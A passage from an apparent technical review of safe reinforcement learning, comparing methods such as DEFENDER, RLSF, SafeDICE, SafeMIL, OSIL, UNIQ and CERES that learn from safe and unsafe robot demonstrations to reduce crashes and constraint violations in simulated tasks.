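The tests used three tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Hopper is a one-legged robot, Walker2d has two legs, and the inverted double pendulum is a two-part pole that the agent must keep balanced. A run lasts up to 1,000 steps and ends early if the robot crashes. Correia and Alexandre trained each agent for 5,000 runs, repeated every experiment three times, and used 50 safe and 50 unsafe demonstrations. The table gives the reward, then the percentage of runs that crashed. Where a row names two measures, the first applies to the safe group.

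| Agent and filter | Hopper | Double pendulum | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC alone | 3,474; 64% | 9,359; 14% | 3,326; 40% |
| SAC, MeanDemoW5 / MeanDemoW10 | 3,600; 11% | 9,357; 22% | 4,281; 13% |
| SAC, MinDemoW5 / MinDemoW10 | 50; 3% | 9,357; 1% | 4,149; 3% |
| SAC, MinDemoW10 / MinDemoW10 | 1; 0% | 9,356; 1% | 3,998; 3% |
| TD3 alone | 2,561; 93% | 9,355; 47% | 4,783; 35% |
| TD3, MeanDemoW5 / MeanDemoW10 | 3,821; 15% | 9,351; 58% | 5,263; 18% |

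On the two legged robots, the mean-based filter removes most of the crashes, and the agent earns more reward than it did without a filter. On the double pendulum, the same filter makes crashes more common with both algorithms. Correia and Alexandre do not explain why. Perhaps the filter ends runs in which the agent would have learned to recover its balance.

The strictest filter, by contrast, nearly eliminates crashes on the double pendulum without reducing the reward, but it stops the agent almost immediately on Hopper. None of the ten selected strategies cut crashes on all three tasks without severely reducing the reward on at least one.

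The number of demonstrations mattered much less than the choice of strategy. With 10 demonstrations of each kind instead of 50, the mean-based filter's crash rate rose from 11 to 16 per cent on Hopper and from 13 to 14 per cent on Walker2d. On the double pendulum it stayed at 22 per cent.

Correia and Alexandre conclude that recording states alone leads to far fewer crashes than recording states and actions. But only two strategies appear in both sets of results, and their crash rates are similar in each. On Hopper with SAC, the rate is 9 per cent for one strategy and 8 per cent for the other, with or without actions. Comparing states alone takes less computing time. The mean-based filter added 43 per cent to SAC's computing time on Hopper, while the slowest state-and-action filter made TD3 take 33 times as long on Walker2d.

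The results also leave out how many runs the filter stopped. A stopped run does not count as a crash, whether or not the robot was in danger, so a low crash rate could come from a filter that recognises danger or from one that interrupts a lot of harmless practice. High rewards suggest that the mean-based filter was not stopping most runs by the end of training, but are weak evidence about the early runs. A filter that checks up to 1,000 times per run also has many chances to be wrong. In his doctoral thesis, *Improving the Robustness of Demonstration Learning* (2025), Correia acknowledges that the comparison strategies can be overprotective.

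### How much had to be known in advance

DEFENDER is meant to make learning safer, but its demonstrations came from an agent learning the same task without protection. Correia and Alexandre trained this agent with SAC and recorded a demonstration after every training run. Doing this on a physical robot would mean crashing it at least 50 times before the filter was ready, and by then the agent could also complete the task safely. Demonstrations from people would avoid this problem, but the experiments did not use any.

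Choosing the strategy also required the three test tasks. The best filter for the double pendulum is useless on Hopper, so a user with a new robot can't rely on a setting from the paper. Trying different settings on a real robot would cause more crashes.

The filter did generalise from one learning algorithm to another on the legged robots, where demonstrations from a SAC agent also protected TD3 agents. But each filter used demonstrations from the task on which it was tested, and no experiment tested a filter on a new goal.

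Reusing a filter on a new task would probably be hard. The distance covers everything in the state, including task movements that have nothing to do with safety. If all the demonstrations show a robot making sandwiches, a robot clearing the table is far from both the safe and the unsafe ones. DEFENDER would still pick the closer group, and that choice might depend on where the robot's arm is rather than on whether it is about to drop something.

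### When a close match is harmless

A run can start like an unsafe demonstration and still end safely. *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?* (2021) calls this the prefix problem and gives the example of a system that is meant to detect the word "cat" but also reacts to the start of "cattle". Waiting for the rest of the word would avoid the mistake but defeat the purpose of an early warning. Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2021), in *Early Classification of Time Series is Meaningful*, defend this kind of early decision and treat it as a matter of estimating costs. A false alarm in DEFENDER wastes a training run, and the error goes unnoticed because nobody sees how the run would have ended.

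Warping can also miss differences between runs. It can match many steps in one run to a single step in another without increasing the distance, so two different runs can have a distance of zero, as *The Induced Matching Distance* (2025) notes. For example, a robot that holds a pan over a flame for one second may pass through the same states in the same order as one that holds it there for a minute. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) gives an example in which an agent that gets stuck halfway through a task earns the same warping-based reward as one that finishes it.

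Warping probably matters very little over short windows. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) found that warping raised the measured similarity between robot trajectories by 1.2 per cent over 7 steps and by 34.1 per cent over 220. Some of DEFENDER's better filters compare two 5-step windows, so a distance without warping might work as well for them.

The most serious problem is that danger often depends on a relation between things, such as whether a cup is on the table or just past its edge. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, tested failure detectors on six robot tasks, such as setting a table and sorting waste. The detectors could compare a run only with successful demonstrations. One of them, a smoothed form of dynamic time warping, did worse than chance on average, scoring 0.23 on one dataset and 0.14 on the other, where random guessing would score 0.28 and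 0.22.

Their own method is also based on similarity, and it scored 0.81 on both datasets. It tracks each object separately, measures how far the object is from the nearest path it took in a demonstration, and gives recent steps more weight. It then checks whether pairs of objects are moving together as they did in the demonstrations, so it can flag a misplaced cup even when the cup's position is within the normal range. Similarity can therefore work well if the distance includes what makes the situation unsafe, but someone has to know which objects and relations to include. The method also tracks only the centres of objects, so it would miss a cup that was in the right place but upside down.

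The choice of threshold also affects performance. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, one trajectory-matching method in the same study scored 0.19 on waste sorting with the best single threshold and 0.55 with a threshold that varied over the course of the run. Rolland and colleagues' own method scored 0.47. DEFENDER has no adjustable threshold and stops a run whenever the unsafe cost is equal to or below the safe cost, however small or large both are.

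### Setting the threshold from a few unsafe runs

A later method keeps DEFENDER's two-sided comparison and adds a threshold with a guarantee. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, have a person watch a robot and stop any run that becomes unsafe. They keep the state at which the person stopped it. During a new run, they score each state $x$ by its distance to the nearest unsafe state minus its distance to the nearest safe one:

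$$s(x)=\min_{x'\in \text{unsafe}} d(x',x)-\min_{y'\in \text{safe}} d(y',x).$$

Low scores indicate danger, so the system raises an alarm when a score is at or below a threshold. Feldman and colleagues set the threshold by scoring each unsafe state as if it were new, comparing it only with the others. Suppose there are 25 unsafe states and the user will accept missing 20 per cent of unsafe runs. The threshold is the 21st lowest of the 25 scores, because $26\times 0.8$ rounds up to 21. A new unsafe state is equally likely to take any of the 26 places in the ranking, so the probability that the alarm catches it is at least 21/26, or about 81 per cent.

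The guarantee covers missed dangers but not false alarms, so a detector with a bad distance measure would meet it by raising the alarm all the time. In a simulated drone test, using both safe and unsafe states gave fewer false alarms than using either alone. Using only safe states worked badly because the drone often started far from any recorded safe run. With 25 unsafe runs, using both did about as well as the best standard classifier tested, a random forest adjusted for the imbalance between safe and unsafe examples.

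The guarantee also assumes that new failures resemble the old ones. Feldman and colleagues varied which side of a room the drone started from, which changed the pillars it tended to hit. The miss rate stayed near the intended 5 per cent when the data included crashes on both sides, but when the data left out one side, the miss rate rose as crashes there became more common.

An agent that responds to the filter can cause the same shift. The unmodified drone controller collided in 52 per cent of runs. When Feldman and colleagues made the controller treat the flagged region as an obstacle, the rate fell only to 32 per cent, and the remaining collisions clustered at the corners of obstacles. Leaving the controller alone until an alarm, then steering the drone towards a recorded safe run, cut collisions to 14 per cent. DEFENDER's agent has 5,000 runs to adapt to a fixed set of examples, so it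 may find crashes that the examples do not cover, much as the Road Runner agent found its classifier's blind spot.

### From resemblance to prediction

More recent work relies less on trajectory similarity. *SAFECAST* (2026) uses dynamic time warping only to remove near-duplicate runs from the data used to train a failure detector, and the detector then identifies danger. In *To Do or Not to Do* (2026), the distance between the robot's current camera image and the images in its demonstrations is one part of a safety score. Fiorino (2026), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning Training through Transformers Filtering*, replaces the distance with a neural network that is trained on safe expert runs and restricts the agent's actions during training. This eliminated unsafe steps in a small grid and reduced them considerably in a simulation of diabetes treatment.

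An unsafe action can also be corrected so that the run continues. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) does this with a filter, and penalises the agent in proportion to the size of each correction. On a real drone flying a figure of eight, constraint violations during training fell from 47.7 per cent to between 2.7 and 11.9 per cent, depending on the settings. The filter requires a model of the drone and a constraint specified in advance, which DEFENDER was designed to work without.

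Other methods try to predict what will happen next. *ReAP* (2026) combines a component that detects signs of failure in the current situation with one that predicts the consequences of the proposed action, and raises an alarm if either does. On three real robot tasks, folding cloth, stacking plates and picking up cubes, its balanced accuracy was 0.71, 0.90 and 0.80, equal to or better than that of six other monitors. The combination also did better than either component alone on a measure that accounts for the timing of the alarm.

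*AnySafe* (2025) uses similarity only to define failure. A user supplies a picture of an outcome to avoid, and the system treats situations that look enough like it as failures. A separate learned function then estimates how close the robot will come to that outcome even if it does its best to stay away. Similarity alone can't show whether a failure is still avoidable, because a car ten metres from a wall looks much the same at walking pace and at motorway speed, but only the slow car can still stop. If the estimate is accurate, the system steps in when the proposed action would make the failure unavoidable.

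## Finding the unsafe steps when only whole trajectories are labelled

DEFENDER can use demonstrations labelled only as a whole, because it only has to measure how close a run is to the safe and unsafe groups. A cost function must assign a cost to every state-action pair, but an unsafe label on a whole run does not show which steps made it unsafe.

Learners find the steps that made a run unsafe by comparing runs. For example, running a red light should appear more often in unsafe runs than in others, while stopping at a junction should appear in both. In RLSF (Chirra et al.), an evaluator labels both safe and unsafe runs. SafeDICE, SafeMIL and OSIL need only a small set of unsafe runs and a larger unlabelled set.

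### Copying the label to every step

Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF) alternates between collecting runs, asking an evaluator to label some of them, and training. A classifier learns to estimate the probability that each step is safe, and its classifications then serve as the cost while the agent trains with a Lagrange multiplier.

The natural way to train the classifier is to multiply its probabilities for all the steps in a run and compare the product with the label, but this fails on long runs. A classifier that gives every step a 99 per cent chance of being safe gives a 1,000-step run a chance of about 0.004 per cent. When Chirra and colleagues tried this method, the gradients either vanished or became enormous.

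RLSF therefore changes the term for unsafe runs. The original term is the probability that at least one step is unsafe, and the replacement is the probability that every step is:

$$1-\prod_t p(s_t,a_t)\quad\longrightarrow\quad \prod_t \big(1-p(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

The learner copies each run's label to all its steps and trains on the steps one at a time, which turns the problem into ordinary classification. Most of the labels copied from an unsafe run are wrong, because most of its steps are harmless. An unsafe step is always labelled correctly, because any run that contains it is unsafe, while a safe step gets a mixture of labels depending on the runs in which it appears.

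With enough data, the estimate for a step is the share of its appearances that come from safe runs. This gives the rule applied earlier to the two suspect cells, which assigns a step a cost of 1 if its share is below one half and 0 otherwise. Suppose an evaluator has labelled 60 drives safe and 40 unsafe. The unsafe drivers all ran the same red light, and most of them had crossed a bridge to get there.

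| Step | Safe drives | Unsafe drives | Estimate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the depot | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Crossing the bridge | 10 | 30 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Running the red light | 0 | 40 | 0 | 1 |

The classifier correctly marks the red light as unsafe, but it also marks the harmless bridge. If the proportions were reversed, with 60 unsafe drives and 40 safe ones, it would also mark leaving the depot as unsafe, even though every drive starts there.

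Chirra and colleagues prove that these errors can make the learned cost too high for a safe step but never too low for an unsafe one. A policy that stays within its budget on the learned cost therefore also stays within it on the true cost. The proof assumes correct labels, a classifier that fits the data exactly, and labelled examples of every step.

Overestimating the cost of a step makes the agent overcautious, and the caution can sustain itself. An agent that avoids the bridge never produces the safe drives across it that would correct the estimate. If the estimate is too low, the agent takes the step and the evaluator's labels correct the error. Chirra and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why agents became too conservative when the learner kept only its most recent feedback. Raising the budget to compensate improved performance on one task, Car Circle, but the safety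 guarantee holds only if the increase is no larger than the overestimate, which nobody knows in advance.

Labelling shorter segments reduces the overestimation, and labelling single steps eliminates it. Whole-run labels led to much larger overestimates on Point Goal, where a robot has to get past small obstacles, than on Point Circle, where it has to stay between two boundaries. PreSa, the method in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, also uses labelled segments.

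### How many runs the evaluator sees

RLSF saves the evaluator's time by showing them only runs that contain enough novel states. It turns each state into a short binary code by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix and keeping the signs of the results, so similar states tend to share a code. A state is novel if its code has not appeared in any labelled run. Fewer runs qualify as the agent's behaviour becomes more repetitive.

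In one comparison, this rule used about 1,950 runs and outperformed methods that could use up to 2,000, chosen at random or by the classifier's uncertainty. Across 14 tasks, the average number of runs shown ranged from 647 to 7,892. The highest figure was for Point Goal, where each run lasts 1,000 steps and every step needed its own label, for a total of nearly 8 million labels. A person would need about 1,750 hours to provide them at the 0.8 seconds per frame that Saunders and colleagues measured in Pong.

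RLSF therefore needs little detail in each label, but it does not learn from a few demonstrations. On 7 of 11 benchmark tasks, that much feedback was enough for it to earn roughly 80 per cent or more of the reward of the best agent trained with the true cost. On Point Circle, with one label per run, it crossed the boundary on 1.9 per cent of steps, compared with 0.4 per cent for the best agent trained with the true cost.

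Chirra and colleagues also reused two of the learned costs on a different robot. They trained the classifier with a simple robot called Point, leaving out inputs that describe the robot's own motion, and then used it to train a four-legged robot called Doggo. On the Goal task, Doggo's average cost was 37.3 with the transferred cost and 40.9 with the true one, against a budget of 40. Its reward was 1.20 with the transferred cost and 1.45 with the true one. The goal and the obstacles stayed the same, so the experiment shows the cost can carry over to a new body but does not test whether it carries over to a new task.

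### Subtracting the unsafe runs from a mixture

Without safe labels, a learner can still treat the unlabelled set as a mixture and subtract the unsafe part. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDICE*, do this with occupancy measures, scaled so that the entries sum to one. If $m$ is the unsafe share of the unlabelled data, then

$$d_{\text{unlabelled}}=(1-m)\,d_{\text{safe}}+m\,d_{\text{unsafe}},\qquad d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{d_{\text{unlabelled}}-m\,d_{\text{unsafe}}}{1-m}.$$

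The few labelled runs give an estimate of $d_{\text{unsafe}}$, so only $m$ is unknown. SafeDICE sets it to the smallest value of $d_{\text{unlabelled}}/d_{\text{unsafe}}$ over all states and actions. This relies on unsafe drivers doing something that safe drivers almost never do. Nearly all occurrences of that behaviour in the unlabelled data come from unsafe drivers, so the ratio there is close to $m$, their overall share of the data.

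| Step | Unsafe set | Unlabelled set | Ratio | Recovered safe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching the junction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Running the red light | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Stopping at the red light | 0 | 0.3 | none | 0.5 |

The smallest ratio is 0.4, so SafeDICE treats 40 per cent of the unlabelled data as unsafe. Subtracting 0.4 times the unsafe column and dividing by 0.6 gives the last column, in which nobody runs the light. Approaching the junction remains in that column because it is as common in the unsafe set as elsewhere.

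If safe drivers sometimes run the light too, the estimate of $m$ is too high and the subtraction removes some safe behaviour. Suppose there is some action that safe drivers take at most $\epsilon$ times as often as unsafe ones. Jang and colleagues then bound the total variation distance between the true and recovered distributions by $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$. Their proof contains a sign error and the correct bound is $\epsilon$, but the two are nearly equal when $\epsilon$ is small. In practice, a neural network estimates the ratios, and because SafeDICE uses the smallest one, a single bad estimate can distort $m$ for the whole dataset.

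SafeDICE then looks for a policy whose visits match the recovered distribution and are possible under the environment's dynamics. It trains that policy by weighted behaviour cloning, which teaches the policy to reproduce recorded actions and uses weights to set how much each recording counts.

The experiments used between 10 and 80 labelled unsafe runs and either 2,000 or 5,000 unlabelled ones. On Walker, a simulated walking robot with a limit on joint speed, plain cloning of the unlabelled data broke the limit in 22 per cent of runs. With only 10 labelled runs, SafeDICE broke it in almost none, with no loss of reward. On Cartpole, where a cart has to swing up a pole and keep within a limited area, violations fell only from 48 to 34 per cent, even with 80 labelled runs. When Walker was tested again with 50, 20, 10 and 5 labelled runs, SafeDICE's lead over the other methods grew as the number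 of labels fell.

The unlabelled data in these tests came from one safe policy and one unsafe policy, the mixture the method assumes. When Burnwal and colleagues later tested SafeDICE on unlabelled runs with a full range of costs, it did about as well as plain behaviour cloning on most tasks.

### Comparing bags of runs

In multiple instance learning, the learner receives labelled bags of items instead of labelled items, and a bag is positive if at least one item in it is positive. In SafeMIL, Burnwal and colleagues fill the bags with runs and treat the safe runs as the positive items, though it would be natural to treat each run as a bag and its steps as the items.

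A bag drawn from the unsafe set contains no safe runs. A bag of $K$ runs drawn from the unlabelled set probably contains at least one. If a fraction $a$ of the unlabelled runs are safe, the probability is

$$1-(1-a)^K.$$

With $a=0.25$, a single run is safe a quarter of the time, but a bag of 8 contains a safe run with probability 0.90 and a bag of 16 with probability 0.99. SafeMIL scores each bag $B$ by the average predicted cost of its runs:

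$$\text{Score}(B)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\tau\in B}\sum_t\gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t),$$

where $\hat c$ is a neural network that gives each step a cost between 0 and 1. To train it, SafeMIL repeatedly draws an unsafe bag $B_n$ and an unlabelled bag $B_u$ and compares their scores using the Bradley–Terry model. This model, published in 1952, turns two scores into the probability that one item beats the other. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the unsafe bag has the higher cost:

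$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\text{Score}(B_n)}}{e^{\text{Score}(B_n)}+e^{\text{Score}(B_u)}}.$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the two bags' scores. It is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the unsafe bag scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. Raising the predicted cost of a step that is equally common in both kinds of bag raises both scores and barely changes the loss. If the step is more common in unsafe bags, raising its cost raises their scores more and reduces the loss, so training assigns costs to single steps using only labels on whole runs.

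### When unsafe runs differ in cost

Burnwal and colleagues' theorem gives $1-(1-a)^K$ as the probability that the unsafe bag also has the higher score. This result requires all unsafe runs to have similar costs. For example, an unlabelled bag with one safe run that costs 10 and three unsafe runs that cost 100 each has an average cost of 77.5. If the labelled unsafe runs also cost 100 each, their bag averages 100 and correctly scores higher. If they are milder violations that cost 60 each, their bag averages 60, and the unlabelled bag scores higher even though it contains a safe run.

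Larger bags do not solve this. SafeMIL's standard bag holds 128 runs, and replacing one unsafe run with a safe one would lower its average cost only from 100 to about 99.3. Large bags average out chance differences, so the result depends on whether the labelled runs cost more on average than the unlabelled set. If a quarter of the unlabelled runs are safe, the unlabelled average is 77.5, so labelled runs that cost 60 fall below it at any bag size. If the labelled runs are worse than the average unlabelled run, large bags make the comparison reliable even when unsafe runs vary a great deal. People should therefore label their worst recordings.

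SafeMIL fills its bags with random slices of 5 or 10 steps, because processing complete runs takes too much computing. Many slices from an unsafe run contain no unsafe steps, so the method again relies on the average over a large bag.

SafeMIL then uses the learned cost to set how strongly the policy copies each unlabelled run. It weights each run by $e^{-C/\beta}$, where $C$ is the run's total predicted cost. With the published setting of $\beta=0.5$, each additional unit of predicted cost cuts a run's weight by a factor of about 7.

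Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeMIL with 50 unsafe and 200 unlabelled runs on six simulated tasks. In three, a robot must move fast without breaking a speed limit, and in the other three it must navigate around hazards or stay within boundaries. The table shows how far each policy's average cost exceeded that of a reference agent trained with the true rewards and costs, so lower is better. T-REX is a preference-based method that treats every unlabelled run as better than every unsafe one, and DWBC trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart.

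| Task | SafeMIL | Best other method | Plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, speed limit | 1.2 | 6.9 (SafeDICE) | 14.7 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 10.2 | 60.4 (T-REX) | 89.8 |
| Ant, speed limit | 0.9 | 25.7 (T-REX) | 38.5 |
| Point-Goal1 | 5.6 | 10.3 (plain cloning) | 10.3 |
| Point-Circle2 | 39.2 | 4.8 (T-REX) | 83.4 |
| Point-Button1 | −10.3 | −15.4 (DWBC) | −10.7 |

SafeMIL was clearly safest on the speed-limit tasks and also did best on Point-Goal1. Burnwal and colleagues report a median improvement of 3.7 times over the best other method. But the table's scale sets the reference agent's cost to zero, so this ratio doesn't mean that the policy's total cost was 3.7 times lower.

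On Point-Button1, every method had a lower cost than the reference agent, and SafeMIL was no safer than plain cloning, so its learned cost seems to have added nothing. On Point-Circle2, T-REX did much better by comparing single slices instead of bags. Larger bags made the policy safer up to a point on Swimmer, but on Point-Goal1, bags of 1 and 8 did slightly better than larger ones.

The data also suited the method. The unsafe runs came from the quarter of the benchmark's recordings with the highest costs and the safe runs from the quarter with the lowest, so the unlabelled set contained no runs with mid-range costs.

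### Adding a contrastive loss and a cost critic

OSIL, a later method from the same researchers, does not use bags, and its unlabelled set can include runs of any cost as long as they earn a high reward. It applies the Bradley–Terry loss to pairs of short slices, one unsafe and one unlabelled. The loss treats the unlabelled slice as the safer of the two, which is right for most pairs but not all.

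OSIL's cost model uses an encoder to turn each state and action into a list of numbers, and a linear layer to turn that list into a cost. A contrastive loss trains the encoder to give similar lists to steps from the same slice and different lists to steps from different slices. Without this loss, the policies were less safe on every task except Swimmer. However, the loss may make neighbouring steps harder to tell apart, so some of the cost of running a red light could spread to the moment before, when the driver could still have braked.

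The other addition is a cost critic, a network that estimates the total learned cost that will follow an action if the agent carries on with its current policy. Speeding up towards an amber light may break no rule, but it makes running the red more likely, and the critic can penalise it for that reason. OSIL trains the policy $\pi$ on

$$L_\pi=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big].$$

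The first term rewards copying the recorded actions, and the second penalises a high predicted cost $Q_c$ from the start of the run. The weight $\alpha$ grows when the policy's choices have a higher predicted cost than the recorded ones and shrinks when they have a lower one. OSIL can push the policy away from an action in the recordings, whereas SafeMIL can only adjust how much the policy copies each run.

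On the same six tasks, Burnwal and colleagues report that OSIL was nearly 2.8 times better on cost than the best method they compared it with. They did not compare it with SafeMIL, so the results don't show which of the two is better.

They also varied the number of unsafe runs on Point-Circle2, using 5, 10, 20 and 50. Safety declined gradually as the number fell, which they attribute to poorer coverage of unsafe behaviour, but OSIL did better than the other methods at every size. It also did better when they replaced 20 per cent of the unsafe runs with random runs from the unlabelled set, although its results worsened as the share of such errors rose towards 50 per cent. Cutting the unlabelled set from 673 runs to 100 gradually made the policy less safe, so learning from a few unsafe runs works best with a large unlabelled set.

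Burnwal and colleagues tested unsafe runs that were also low in reward on Point-Circle2 and Point-Goal1, and none of the methods learned a safe policy. A robot can earn little reward by standing still, circling or heading the wrong way, and a small set of unsafe runs can't cover every way of earning low reward as well as every way of being unsafe.

### Harmless differences between the sets

The main weakness of all these methods is that they penalise whatever is common in the unsafe set and rare elsewhere, whether or not it is harmful. Suppose a company's recordings of drivers running red lights all come from night shifts, while its unlabelled recordings are mostly from the daytime. A penalty for driving at night would separate the two sets at least as well as a penalty for running red lights.

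The Bradley–Terry loss can even be lower for the wrong explanation. Suppose that each unsafe drive lasts 1,000 steps, all at night, and spends 2 of them running the light. Suppose also that no unlabelled drive contains a violation or takes place at night, and that there is no discounting. If the violation gets the maximum cost of 1 per step, the unsafe drives' total cost is higher by 2 and the loss is 0.13. If darkness gets that cost instead, the difference is 1,000 and the loss is practically zero.

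Short slices make this worse. Only about 0.6 per cent of the 5-step slices from such a drive include any part of the violation, so a bag of 128 contains fewer than one such slice on average, while all 128 show a car driving in the dark.

Speed limits are a favourable test because the unsafe robots' speed distinguishes them for much of the run and is itself the violation. SafeMIL had its largest margins on those tasks. Hazards that the robot touches only briefly are harder to detect. Burnwal and colleagues found that OSIL's predicted total cost for each run agreed well with the true total on Walker2d, Ant and Point-Circle2, but only partly on Swimmer, Point-Goal1 and Point-Button1.

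Replacing OSIL's learned cost with the true cost made almost no difference on the speed-limit tasks. On Point-Goal1 and Point-Button1, the agent with the learned cost stayed safe but earned less reward than the agent with the true cost. This would be expected if the learned cost also penalised some harmless behaviour, although the experiment does not identify any.

A mistaken penalty may do little damage on the original task. If the company only needs a car that drives by day, copying the daytime recordings is fine. But if it reuses the cost function to train a car for night deliveries, every action carries the same penalty for darkness, which does little to help the agent tell a safe night drive from a dangerous one. The SafeMIL and OSIL experiments don't include such a change of task.

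As with the two suspect cells, a few safe night drives or some daytime violations would help, but more night-time violations would not. RLSF can collect such runs because its evaluator labels what the agent does during training, unless the learned cost has already taught the agent not to drive at night. The other methods are limited to the recordings they are given.

### Avoiding bad behaviour without learning a cost

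A learner that only needs a safe policy for one task can skip the cost function and train the policy to differ from the unsafe runs. For SafeDICE, Jang and colleagues considered doing this by maximising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, between the policy's visits and the unsafe ones. They rejected this method because the divergence has no upper limit, which makes training unstable.

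Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024) use a different measure of distance in *UNIQ*. Their method searches for a reward function that gives low rewards to the unsafe runs, together with a policy that earns high rewards under that function. They prove that this is equivalent to maximising a statistical distance between the policy and the unsafe behaviour. Because there are few unsafe runs, UNIQ estimates the averages it needs from the larger unlabelled set, giving more weight to steps that are relatively more common in the unsafe runs.

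Hoang and colleagues compared six methods on four navigation tasks, each with three mixtures of safe and unsafe runs in the unlabelled set. UNIQ had the lowest cost in all 12 cases, but its reward was sometimes much lower than that of plain cloning. With the smallest share of safe data on Point-Button, UNIQ's cost was 12.2, compared with 92.9 for plain cloning, and its reward was 8.8, compared with 25.9. On Car-Button, its cost was 35.9, compared with 132.3, and its reward was 2.3, compared with 14.1.

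Some of that loss is probably unavoidable, because the unsafe runs on these tasks earned much higher rewards than the safe ones. But a policy that moves away from everything in the unsafe runs also moves away from their good steps. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that undesirable runs may contain good actions and leave extracting them to future work.

A set of good demonstrations gives the policy something to move towards as well. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, use good, bad and unlabelled runs and minimise

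$$D_{\text{KL}}(d_\pi\,\|\,d_{\text{good}})-\alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}(d_\pi\,\|\,d_{\text{bad}}).$$

The problem is convex as long as $\alpha$ is at most 1, which means that the weight on matching good behaviour must be at least as large as the weight on avoiding bad behaviour. Both divergences contain the same convex term, $\sum d_\pi\log d_\pi$, and everything else is linear in $d_\pi$, so the combined objective has the single nonlinear term $(1-\alpha)\sum d_\pi\log d_\pi$. Subtracting one divergence from another usually makes a problem hard to solve, because there may be many local solutions that are not the best one, but convexity rules these out.

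Like SafeDICE, both of these methods return a policy, so they produce no separate rule to reuse on another task. The cost functions from RLSF, SafeMIL and OSIL can be put into a new CMDP with a different reward to test whether they still separate safe behaviour from unsafe.

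## Learning which actions to block

A learned cost function changes an agent's policy over many runs, but it does not stop any particular action. Stopping one requires a check on each action the agent proposes, and the examples have to show which actions are dangerous in which states, such as accelerating rather than braking before a red light.

### Limits on the next action

*Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) introduced CERES, an algorithm that learns limits on an agent's actions. Each example pairs a state with an action. A pair is negative if the action makes failure inevitable, as when a car keeps accelerating past the last point where it could brake in time. It is positive if the agent can still recover afterwards.

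A neural network takes the current state $s$ and produces a few linear limits on the action $x$. If the agent proposes an action $\tilde x$ that breaks a limit, CERES replaces it with the closest action that satisfies them all:

$$x^*=\arg\min_x \|x-\tilde x\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i(s)\cdot x\le h_i(s)\ \text{ for every } i .$$

Suppose a robot's action $(x,y)$ moves it $x$ centimetres east and $y$ centimetres north. There is a hole to the north-east, and the network produces the limits $0.6x+0.8y\le 2$ and $y\le 4$. If the robot's proposed action is $(5,5)$, the left side of the first limit is 7, which is 5 too high. The vector $(0.6,0.8)$ has length 1, so the smallest correction that meets this limit is 5 centimetres in the opposite direction. Subtracting $5\times(0.6,0.8)=(3,4)$ gives the corrected action $(2,1)$, which meets the first limit exactly and also satisfies the second.

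Pham and colleagues train the network with a penalty on each pair. For a positive pair, the penalty is the largest amount by which it breaks any limit. A negative pair has to break only one limit, so its penalty is the smallest margin by which it satisfies them. If $(5,5)$ were a positive example, it would break the two limits by 5 and 1, for a penalty of 5. If $(1,1)$ were a negative example, it would satisfy them by 0.6 and 3, for a penalty of 0.6, and training would tighten the first limit, which is closer to excluding it.

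The network could avoid all penalties by setting every number to zero, so Pham and colleagues fix the length of each vector $g_i$ at 1. They also build the limits around a point that satisfies all of them, so at least one action is always permitted, though it may be unsafe.

Linear limits also permit every weighted average of two permitted actions. If a robot can steer left or right around a pillar, driving straight into it is an average of the two. Limits that permit both turns therefore permit the collision, and the network has to rule out one of the turns to prevent it.

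In the first test, a person steered an agent through a simulated maze 500 times, which gave 7,228 positive pairs. A program produced 15,994 negative pairs, partly by trying moves from the same positions and keeping those that hit a hole or the outer wall. An agent that learned the task with the resulting limits earned a higher reward than an unrestricted agent at both the start and the end of training.

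The program also reversed each of the person's steps and labelled the reversed step negative. But a reversed step only returns the agent to a place the person had just passed through safely. These labels train the network to treat moving away from the target as wrong, so the limits partly reflect the task rather than the danger.

### Recovery attempts as new examples

When an agent has momentum, a mistake may cause a crash many steps later, so a program can't find the negative pairs by trying single moves. In that case, CERES collects its own examples while the agent learns. If a run ends in failure, its last pair is certainly negative. Earlier pairs are positive if the agent survived for a set number of steps after them, and the pairs in between are uncertain.

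A second policy, the recovery policy, starts from these uncertain states and earns reward only for surviving. If it survives for the set number of steps, CERES marks the pair that led to that state as positive, along with all earlier pairs in the run. If it fails several times, CERES marks the pair as negative, along with all later ones. Suppose a car hits a wall at step 100 and the 39 steps before it are uncertain. If the car can recover after step 80, all steps up to 80 are positive and the next attempt can start after step 90. Each test halves the uncertain stretch, so CERES finds the last recoverable step in about six tests.

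The labels depend on how good the recovery policy is. Early in training, the policy will probably fail from states that a better one could escape, which makes the limits too cautious. The method must also return the agent to a chosen state, which is easy in a simulator but hard on a physical robot.

Pham and colleagues tested this version among randomly placed obstacles. With CERES, the agent could learn even when its task policy received only the agent's state and the target's position, because the constraint network received the distances to obstacles and handled obstacle avoidance.

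### Estimating the chance of failure later

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, replace the limits with an estimate of risk. Their method, SQRL, receives a binary signal $I(s)$, which is 1 if the robot has failed, for example by falling over, and 0 otherwise. From this signal it trains a safety critic, a network that estimates the discounted probability of a later failure:

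$$Q(s,a)=I(s)+\big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

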